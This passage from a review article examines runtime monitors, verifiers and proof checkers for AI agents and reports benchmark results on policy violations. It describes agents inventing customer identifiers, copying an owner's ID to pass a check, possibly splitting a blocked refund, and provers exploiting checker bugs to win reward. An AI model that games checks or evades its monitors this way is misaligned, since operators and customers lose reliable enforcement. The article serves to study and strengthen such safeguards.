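| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, with users trying to break a rule | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

On the medical tasks, when the agent had two general-purpose tools for reading and writing records instead of eight specific ones, violations rose to 39% on ordinary tasks and 78% on adversarial ones. Across all settings, violations occurred in 20% to 78% of tasks.

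The fall from 52% to 20% between GPT-4o and GPT-5 supports the view that better models follow written rules more often. The true improvement may be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify a further 10% of GPT-5's airline runs. Some of their checks needed information that the original tools didn't ask for, such as the customer's ID. In those cases they paused the run, asked the model to repeat its call with the extra information, and then resumed the run. If the model couldn't supply it, they counted the run as unsafe. Some of the violations may therefore be harmless calls that the agent couldn't justify.

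The researchers report no violations with the checks switched on. This follows from their definition of a violation, not from a measurement, because the checks reject every call that would count as one. The in-car benchmark has its own measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on a language model as judge and covers more than the enforceable rules. On that measure, compliance rose from 83% to 97%, so some violations probably remained.

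Task success rose in every comparison. The researchers suggest that a refusal stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result, and that the error message helps it find a permitted route. The gains were statistically significant on the in-car tasks and, compared with the same eight tools without checks, on the medical tasks. The airline gains could easily be due to chance, particularly GPT-5's increase from 68% to 70% on 50 tasks. It is safer to conclude that these checks did not noticeably reduce success than that they generally raise it.

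The checks can also be weaker than they look. In the airline test, the cancellation tool gained a field for the customer's ID, which the software compared with the ticket owner's. But the agent fills in that field, so if it has already looked up the ticket and the record shows the owner's ID, it can copy that ID and pass the check no matter who is asking. A safer design would take the ID from the customer's login.

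### When a language model does the checking

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions but agents rarely finished their tasks safely, a result included in Dantas and colleagues' review. It is the most discouraging result on whether agents still finish their tasks when a guard blocks some of their actions, so the design of the experiment matters.

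The researchers ran 2,970 episodes of airline and retail customer service with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest version, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model played three roles, planning a step, proposing a call, and then judging the proposal as a verifier. One verifier had general instructions about correctness, and the other also had the policy's rules in its prompt. If the verifier rejected a proposal, the model could try again, but after three rejected attempts the system accepted the last one.

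An episode counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task without breaking the policy.

| Model and tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, general verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
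| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe success, the share of tasks the models completed within the rules, was below 5% in all but one setting. It was no higher without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates.

The 94% figure applies to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks and is difficult to reconcile with the other results. A separate audit program found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes, counting runs with and without a verifier together. Only a third of those episodes had no verifier. Even if all of that third contained a violation, about nine in ten of the runs with a verifier must have contained one too. The system accepted a proposal after three rejections in only 28 episodes of the whole study, so such acceptances can't explain these violations. The verifier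 probably approved most of the calls that contained them.

In one of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs without a verifier, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the retail software accepted this as identification, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. A program could catch this by requiring every identifier in a call to have appeared earlier in the customer's messages or a tool's result. Sah and colleagues recommend a similar check and accept that a text-only verifier isn't enough.

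There is less evidence about what agents do after a rejection than the headline suggests. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded after 8 of 25 safety rejections on airline tasks and none of three on retail tasks. Across both models, 21.3% of episodes with neither a verifier rejection nor a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with only a rejection and 7.7% of those with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections and errors, so part of that drop may not be due to the rejections.

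The experiment therefore provides little evidence about symbolic enforcement. Its verifier could miss violations, as any language model can, and the system let the agent proceed after three refusals. The experiment does show that a small model is a poor judge of its own proposals. The extra planning and judging also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an increase that a program looping through a trace wouldn't cause.

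### Small models behind a symbolic check

Kamath and colleagues provide a better test because they put a symbolic check around small open models on the same two kinds of customer-service task. The table shows how often the agents completed the task without a violation.

| Model | Retail, no guard | Retail, AgentSpec | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no guard | Airline, AgentSpec | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
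| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 26.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% | 32.0% | 52.8% | 14.7% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |

Even the smallest model could make useful progress after a refusal. The share of retail tasks it completed safely nearly quadrupled, and the share of its runs without a violation rose from 23.5% to 100%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Sah and colleagues, who used other models, a much weaker model to play the customer, and a different definition of a violation. But they count against the idea that small agents generally can't continue after a refusal.

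The quality of the guard makes a large difference. DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether actions follow a written policy, reduced Qwen3-32B's rate of safe success on retail tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%. It also missed violations in 23% of the runs.

The way Agent-C rejects a call also affects how often the agent succeeds safely. With open models, Agent-C can go back a few tokens and have the model write a different call, because it can read the model's probabilities. With hosted models, it has to discard the whole response and ask again. When Kamath and colleagues used this second method with Qwen3-8B, conformance stayed at 100% but safe success on retail tasks fell from 42.1% to 36.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, where only the second method was possible, Agent-C raised safe success by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Stronger models break fewer rules without a check, so there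 are fewer failures for it to correct.

The developers produced these results themselves and scored the agents against the rules that Agent-C enforces. AgentSpec is also a symbolic monitor, but it conformed on only 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks. Kamath and colleagues, who encoded the policies for both systems, report that AgentSpec did not enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. A symbolic monitor can enforce only the rules that it can express and that its users have written.

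### Checking the plan before the agent acts

A monitor that checks one call at a time can let an agent take several permitted steps towards a dead end. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, tries to prevent this by making the agent write a complete plan first. The plan is a small program that can branch but not loop. Each state in the program makes a tool call, and the result determines the next state.

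Suppose the agent plans to look up a reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked it, and cancel if the answer is 24 hours or less. Before the agent makes any call, Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software automatically, examines three things:

- whether every tool call meets the tool's own conditions
- whether the plan could get stuck in a state with no way forward
- whether every path through the plan satisfies the policy

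To check the policy, Soteria adds an imaginary log of calls to the plan. On the path that ends in a cancellation, this log contains one cancellation and no check for flown flights, so the formula fails and Dafny rejects the plan. The agent receives a description of the failure and can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the best one and warns the agent which rules remain unproved.

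Long plans are hard to get right, so the researchers prepared verified sub-plans for common procedures such as cancellations and refunds. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed when the agent could use these sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write the whole plan itself.

While the agent works, Soteria displays the remaining steps of the plan and removes branches that no longer apply. In the usual mode, the agent may depart from the plan as long as the monitor finds no violation. For example, it can look up a second reservation if the customer also asks about one. A strict mode allows only planned calls, so it would block that harmless lookup.

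He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline, 114 retail and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, while the other methods reached at most 93% conformance. For each model, the table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation under Soteria and under the best alternative, counting no guard as an alternative.

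| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

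The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. These are also the developers' own results, and most come from a single run. When they repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three plan revisions instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so that comparison doesn't show a clear advantage for Soteria over a monitor alone.

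The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, seems to come mostly from the plan rather than from blocking. Without a guard, the model often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. In one run it made 11 lookups before giving up on a simple exchange. It carried out the expected change in 57% of the tasks that required one, and Soteria's plans raised this to 100%.

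The unguarded Opus 4.6 may also be an unusually weak baseline. It completed 46.5% of retail tasks without a violation, whereas Kamath and colleagues measured 76.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. Much of this gap could be because He and colleagues ran their models at a low reasoning setting and scored them on different rules. A model that reasons for longer might gain less from a plan.

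Their experiment with separate components gives more direct evidence about blocking. On airline tasks, adding the monitor to verified plans raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate of safe success from 50% to 60% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 38% to 62%. The share of tasks completed, safely or not, rose from 54% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Agents that would have broken a rule to finish a task mostly found a permitted way to finish it, or made up for lost tasks by completing others.

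On Toolathlon, however, enforcement reduced the number of tasks completed. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, though it broke a rule in more than half of those. With Soteria it completed 18.6%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Whether this reduction is worthwhile depends on how much harm the violations would have caused. Many of the violations concerned files that the agent wrote without reading them back.

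Soteria can also raise costs, because it writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

The 100% figure depends on the rules as well as the monitor. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers validated them by hand, which took a few hours for each benchmark. At least one published rule seems too weak. It permits a cancellation if the customer has insurance, but the sample plan in the same paper also requires the reason to be health or bad weather. If the monitor used the rule as published, an insured customer who had changed their mind could have cancelled without the run counting as a violation.

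### What the trace leaves out

A monitor can't enforce a rule about something that it can't find in the trace or look up elsewhere. In the airline policy, for example, the agent must get the customer's agreement before it changes a booking. The customer agrees in conversation, but the rules apply to tool calls, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called "action_confirmed", which only records the customer's approval in the trace. Because the agent calls this tool itself, the entry shows only that the agent reported an approval. An agent that misread "let me think about it" as approval could call the tool and then change the booking without the monitor detecting a violation. Hong and colleagues suggest a confirmation button that the customer presses, which would record the approval directly.

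The same problem affects changes made outside the conversation. If a colleague at the airport rebooks the passenger while the agent is working, the agent's trace still contains the old itinerary. Agent-C's database queries would detect the change if the colleague had already entered it. Designers should therefore identify, for each rule, which record would prove that the rule was kept and who or what creates that record. If the agent creates it, the rule constrains only what the agent reports, and the designers need another source before they can rely on the rule.

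## Accepting only answers that pass a checker

In generate-and-check, a language model proposes an answer and a small program accepts or rejects it. Users have to trust this checker, but not the model. If the checker rejects the answer, it returns the error to the model, which tries again. The system can discard many wrong proofs, plans or programs this way because they do no harm until someone relies on them. A monitor, by contrast, has to stop a forbidden tool call before it runs, because a payment or cancellation may be impossible to undo.

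### Why checking can be easier than finding

To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, we could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

The difference is larger for plans. If a delivery robot has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. To check one of them, a program starts from a description of the initial situation. For each action it tests whether the robot could take it, then updates the description. After 20 steps it tests whether the robot has reached its goal.

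Checking isn't always this easy. Running a plan can't confirm that it's the shortest possible, because that depends on every other plan too. Likewise, running code on 1,000 inputs doesn't establish that it works on the rest. In these cases the model has to supply a proof along with its answer. The proof may be much harder to write than the answer, but a program can still check it step by step.

### How many accepted answers are wrong

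Suppose a share p of the model's candidates are correct, and the checker accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

A sound checker accepts no wrong candidates (f = 0), so 100% of the candidates it accepts are correct whatever p is, though only with respect to the statement it checks. The table compares this with a checker that accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones.

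| Candidates that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct, 1% of wrong ones pass | Accepted answers that are correct, sound checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 100% |

A checker that accepts a few wrong answers is least reliable on hard problems, where the model is seldom right and people most need the check. It also looks more efficient than it is. If 1% of candidates are correct, a sound checker needs about 100 attempts to find an answer. A checker that also accepts about 1% of wrong candidates needs only about 50, but half of the answers it accepts are wrong. A sound checker that rejects some correct candidates needs more attempts, but the answers it accepts are still correct.

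The 1% figure may also change, because a model that learns from a checker's verdicts can come to favour wrong answers that pass. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports at least three wrong proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed because of a bug in older versions of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The paper warns that provers will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

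### What a proof assistant's kernel does

Lean is a proof assistant, like Agda, which Vehicle uses. Lean's core proof checker is called the kernel. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't put text where it needs a number.

For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we write a function that takes such a pair and returns it in reverse order. The kernel checks that the first item returned proves B and the second proves A. A long theorem needs many more of these checks, but the kernel never has to search for the next step.

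People seldom write these expressions by hand. They use tactics, programs that search for a step and build the expression for it. A faulty tactic or language model can produce a bad expression, but an expression counts as a proof only if the kernel accepts it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a large collaborative project in Lean that used automated provers outside Lean in the same way. Their output became part of a Lean proof, which the kernel then checked.

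A reader who trusts the kernel still has to check the statement, whether the proof contains "sorry" (the word that marks an unfinished step), and which axioms the proof assumes. Lean has a command that lists these axioms.

### Mathematics written by machines

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind created in 2024, combined a neural network with Lean. The network proposes steps and lemmas, which are intermediate results, and a tree search explores the resulting partial proofs. AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the encyclopaedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* calls it the first AI system to reach medal standard there. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular lemma. This makes its proofs harder to learn from but no less certain, because their correctness depends only on Lean.

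By 2026, language models were producing research mathematics faster than people could review it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

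Errors turned up within a day. As Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. A faithful Lean version of the faulty argument would have failed at the step with the sign error. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

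A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write that argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The kernel's approval established the claim, but it didn't show whether the original argument was correct.

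Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution in September with a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean, reached by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI responded, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

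A mathematician can rely on the Lean proof when using the theorem, but has to separately check any step reused from the paper. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the startup Axiom publishes readable proofs alongside Lean versions in peer-reviewed journals, so human referees also examine the written argument.

### Programs that come with proofs

A model can also write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. In one ambitious example, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. (A program that didn't compress anything would satisfy that theorem too, so it can't be the whole specification.)

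The author of kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. He removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would tell the Claude agent running the test that the code was verified. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

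- **The archive parser**, about which the agents had proved nothing, trusted the file size stated in an archive's header. A 156-byte file could claim to contain exabytes of data and crash the program.
- **Lean's runtime**, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses, miscalculated the memory needed for an extremely large array. It reserved about 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end.

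Earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, similarly found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

This is strong evidence for lean-zip, but it is one program, and models still fail on many shorter tasks. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the code-writing part of VERINA, a benchmark of code and specification writing. The model scored 64.0% when software checked each finished answer and the model had up to four attempts. The score rose to 76.5% when software checked the model's reasoning along the way.

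### Checking an answer before it is finished

If a model makes a wrong move early in a maze, everything it writes afterwards may be wasted. The interwhen system tries to catch such errors while the model is still reasoning. At intervals, it starts a second copy of the model from the text so far and asks that copy for the facts a checker needs, such as the moves already made. Ordinary code then tests those facts.

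The main model keeps writing while the check runs. If the code finds a violation, the system discards everything after the checked point, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue from there. The system waits for the check only before tool calls that would change something. After five corrections, it stops and returns "No solution".

With four attempts and the same checking code, this method solved 97.9% of mazes, compared with 88.8% when the code checked only finished answers. On a set of questions about maps, the scores were 85.3% and 74.8%.

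An accepted answer satisfies every check as long as the second copy extracted the facts correctly. In the maze tests, the second copy made errors in 0.04% of cases. That rate is low, but because the checker relies on a learned component, the whole process isn't sound even when the code is. For tool calls, a program can read the arguments directly, and the researchers found no extraction errors in 14,600 calls.

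A language model can also write the checks from a policy document. In one version, it produces a formal specification, the checking code and a Lean proof that the code matches the specification, so a person needs to review only the specification. On customer-service tasks from the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, these checks led to a score of 83.8%, close to the 87.7% with Python checks validated by people.

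Checks based on the written policy alone raised the score from 32.2% to 42.1%, which is a small part of the gain to the paper's headline 87.7%. The researchers then examined some of the agent's runs and added rules that the policy didn't contain, which raised the score to 71.1%. For example, the policy allowed a customer up to 2 GB of extra data, but the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB. The rest of the gain came from a small language model that read each request and listed the tool calls the request should require. The 42.1% is therefore a better estimate of what a company would achieve by enforcing its existing policy.

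### Whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and one of the developers of interwhen, has long argued that language models can't plan reliably on their own. A model can write something that reads like a plan without working out whether each action will be possible at that point in the plan. Asking the model to check its own plan doesn't solve this, because the check requires the same reasoning. But models contain a lot of knowledge about everyday tasks, so they are useful for suggesting plans. In his LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a complete plan, external verifiers test it and return any errors, and the process repeats until a plan passes.

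Bhat and colleagues' results partly support his view of self-checking. On the map questions, Qwen3 scored 74.7% unaided and 73.9% when it criticised and revised its own answers. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, self-criticism reached 96.1% and interwhen 97.2%, so outside help adds little on some tasks, even for a fairly small model.

Stronger models also tend to gain less from checks. The table shows scores on telecoms tasks, where the agent had all the customer's details from the start, and on travel-booking tasks.

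| Tasks | Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Qwen3-30B | 32.2% | 87.7% |
| Telecoms | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 84.3% |
| Telecoms | GPT-5.4 Mini | 71.5% | 94.7% |
| Travel | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Travel | GPT-5.4 Mini | 23.5% | 27.8% |
| Travel | GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 57.7% |

On the travel tasks, GPT-5.4 without checks scored about twice as high as GPT-5.4 Mini with them. It still fell well short of a perfect score, and adding the checks made little difference, probably because they didn't cover most of its mistakes. These tasks also involve using tools and understanding requests, so a failure isn't necessarily a failure to plan. Soteria's plans are a more direct test, and only 38 of the 60 that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote from scratch passed the verifier.

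The claim that models fail without a checker is about particular models and tasks. Parts of it already look too strong, and better models may overturn more of it. But an unchecked answer will still carry no guarantee, however much models improve. If a model gets 99% of plans right, its users still don't know which plans are wrong, whereas a sound checker can test the plan they are about to use.

Whether users need a checker depends on how much harm a mistake would do, just as the need to enforce a rule depends on how much harm breaking it would do. Better models also need fewer attempts, since their first answer passes more often. Where nobody can write a verifier, LLM-Modulo can't be used, and users have to rely on the model's track record.

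### Proof-carrying neurosymbolic code

Vehicle's users have to trust Marabou, a large, complicated program. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) notes that bugs and rounding errors can make such verifiers unsound. She proposes that systems containing a network should carry proofs that a much smaller program can check.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which developers write a program and its proofs together so that the two stay consistent. For a system containing a network, the proof has the same three parts as Vehicle's proof about the car in a crosswind. The first part shows that the trained network has a certain property, the second that any network with that property behaves as required once software converts its inputs and outputs to real-world units, and the third that this behaviour keeps the whole system safe. Developers who retrain their network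 have to prove only the first part again, because the other two hold for any network with the property.

The first part relies on the verifier, which can supply a certificate that is easy to check. In the earlier example, the network has two inputs and its output y must not exceed 1.5. When both units are active, y equals 2x₁ − 1, so a violation would require 2x₁ > 2.5. But x₁ ≤ 1, and doubling this second inequality gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate only has to contain the multiplier 2 for the second inequality. A checker does the multiplication and confirms that no number can satisfy both.

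The Farkas lemma ensures that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Marabou's certificate lists these multipliers for every case, in a tree that shows how Marabou split the units into active and inactive. The first checker for these certificates was an ordinary C++ program that could make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved it correct. Vehicle doesn't yet include such a checker, and verifiers that give only probabilistic guarantees have no equivalent certificates.

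### Where checkers have failed

In the summer of 2026, people and AI models found several ways to make Lean accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a proof can be turned into a proof of any theorem. The release notes of Lean (2026) and its July update describe the defects, which were in different parts of the software.

| Where the defect lay | Effect on independent checkers |
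|---|---|
| Kernel, handling of nested data types | nanoda did not have this bug |
| Kernel, test of whether an expression is a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not |
| Kernel, memory of earlier comparisons | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| Runtime, counter that tracks memory use | nanoda was unaffected |
| Outside library for arithmetic on large numbers | Checkers that don't use the library catch the errors |

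The comparison bug shows how subtle these bugs can be. After finding that a equals b and b equals c, the kernel recorded that a equals c. That inference is valid in mathematics, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise that two things are equal, so its answer could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. OpenAI's internal models found the bug, and an OpenAI agent used it to construct two false proofs.

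The bug in nested data types became the best known. According to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and published it on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of his report.

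Running a second, independently written checker helps, because a false proof then has to pass both. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit the Lean bug and a separate bug in nanoda at the same time. Another bug affected both programs.

Other defects lay outside the kernel and were easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a false proof whose list of axioms contains an extra entry that makes the proof rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Lean's community has released a tool, comparator, that allows only a conservative set of axioms, but it didn't stop the bug in nested data types.

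*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from that summer that AI will produce so many proofs that most flaws will escape notice. The paper is right that Lean's advertised "absolute correctness" was overstated, and that a false theorem can spread to every proof that builds on it. But its prediction doesn't follow from these cases. Once developers fix a kernel, anyone can rerun the stored proofs and find those that no longer pass, without a referee rereading them.

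## Turning intentions into formal rules

A proof checker can't tell whether a theorem says what its author meant, and a monitor can't tell whether its rule does. Suppose a shop's policy is that refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. A developer writes this as a check on each refund call:

∀r ∈ Refund. r.amount ≤ 50 ∨ approved(r)

If an agent refunds $30 twice on the same order, both calls pass, and the agent has paid out $60 without approval. This can happen innocently, when a customer reports one damaged item and then another. But an agent whose $60 refund has just been blocked might also split it in two.

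The developer can repair the rule by checking a total:

∀r ∈ Refund. total(r) ≤ 50 ∨ approved(r)

Here total(r) is the amount of r plus all earlier refunds on the same order. The original check needed only the proposed call, but this one also needs the amount already refunded on the order. The trace of one conversation may not contain that amount, because the customer can come back the next day and talk to another agent. The total therefore belongs in the order database, and the software has to check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, two $30 refunds proposed at the same moment could both pass, because the software could check each against an earlier total of zero.

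The repair also requires decisions that the original sentence left open. The limit could apply to each order, each customer or each day. If a manager approves a $60 refund, a further $5 refund on the same order may or may not need approval. A developer who doesn't ask the policy's author makes these decisions alone, perhaps without noticing.

### Drafting rules automatically

Writing formal rules by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers have language models draft them, a process called autoformalisation. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that turns an agent's instructions into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. It has four steps:

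1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the possible actions and the data each request can contain.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents, and drafts a set of rules.
3. Ordinary software, the "hard critic", checks the syntax and whether the rules fit the schema. It also looks for rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. The model gets up to three more attempts to fix any errors.
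4. A language model, the "soft critic", compares the rules with the original text using a scoring guide.

A program outside the agent then applies the finished rules to every tool call and blocks the call if the program fails. People can also review the rules because Cedar is fairly easy to read.

The faulty refund rule would pass the hard critic. Its syntax is valid, it refers to real fields, it blocks some calls and allows others, and it contradicts nothing. Only the soft critic or a person could detect that it misses split refunds. The repaired rule is also awkward to write in Cedar, which evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. Other software would have to store the total and supply it with each request. Mondl and colleagues leave to future work both rules about the order of actions and policies that can refer to an agent's history.

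Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on the medical policy that Hong and colleagues had generated for MedAgentBench. They count 88 rules in it, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had written checks for by hand. Mondl and colleagues say that their Cedar rules cover substantially more. They replayed recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar would have blocked at least one call.

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs blocked | Runs that tried to change a record | Of these, blocked |
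|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General-purpose | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Specific | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Specific, with hand-written checks | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | General-purpose | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Specific | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Specific, with hand-written checks | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

The ordinary tasks are legitimate requests, yet Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as evidence of wide coverage, but a single rule against all changes would have blocked all 259. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Because the runs were recordings, the agent could not ask for confirmation and try again.

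Some of the blocked runs had probably done their task correctly. With the hand-written checks on, Hong and colleagues counted 67% of ordinary runs as successful, and Cedar blocked 56%. If both figures cover the same runs, at least 23% were both successful and blocked. Some of those blocks may be justified, since a run can reach the right result while breaking the policy. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether agents could still do their work, but they warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

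Some of the rules didn't come from the policy text, because the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy constraints from the software that Hong and colleagues had written. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired, 15 came from the policy and 14 from that software. The experiment shows that a language model can produce a working set of Cedar rules, but it doesn't yet show that the rules are the right ones.

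### How often the translation is right

The best-known figure on translation accuracy is much less encouraging. In *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of the benchmark's planning tasks correctly. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, mainly because of this result. The range comes from two models that are now old: GPT-4o, which scored 24.8% with no examples, and Gemma 2 27B, an open model that scored 34.2% after the researchers had trained it on the task.

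The models had to write in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Zuo and colleagues gave each model the domain file and an English description, and asked it to write the problem file. The tasks came from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

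Two problem files can look different and still describe the same task. To compare them, a program adds any facts that the goal implies but doesn't state, turns each file into a graph, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the graphs are identical. A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's files, but by this test only 24.8% described the right task. So in roughly 70% of cases, a planner could have produced a valid plan for the wrong task.

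The models often sorted objects into types, as other versions of these puzzles do, even though the domain file they were given had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake, so many of the errors had little to do with misunderstanding the request.

Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 60 tasks each from the same benchmark. If a draft failed a check, the model could revise it up to twice.

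| Model | First draft correct | Final version correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

With one worked example in the prompt, the final scores were 41.7%, 98.3% and 100%, so most of the improvement came from better models rather than from the checks. The 24.8% figure is out of date for leading models on these tasks, although newer models may have trained on the benchmark, which has been public since 2024.

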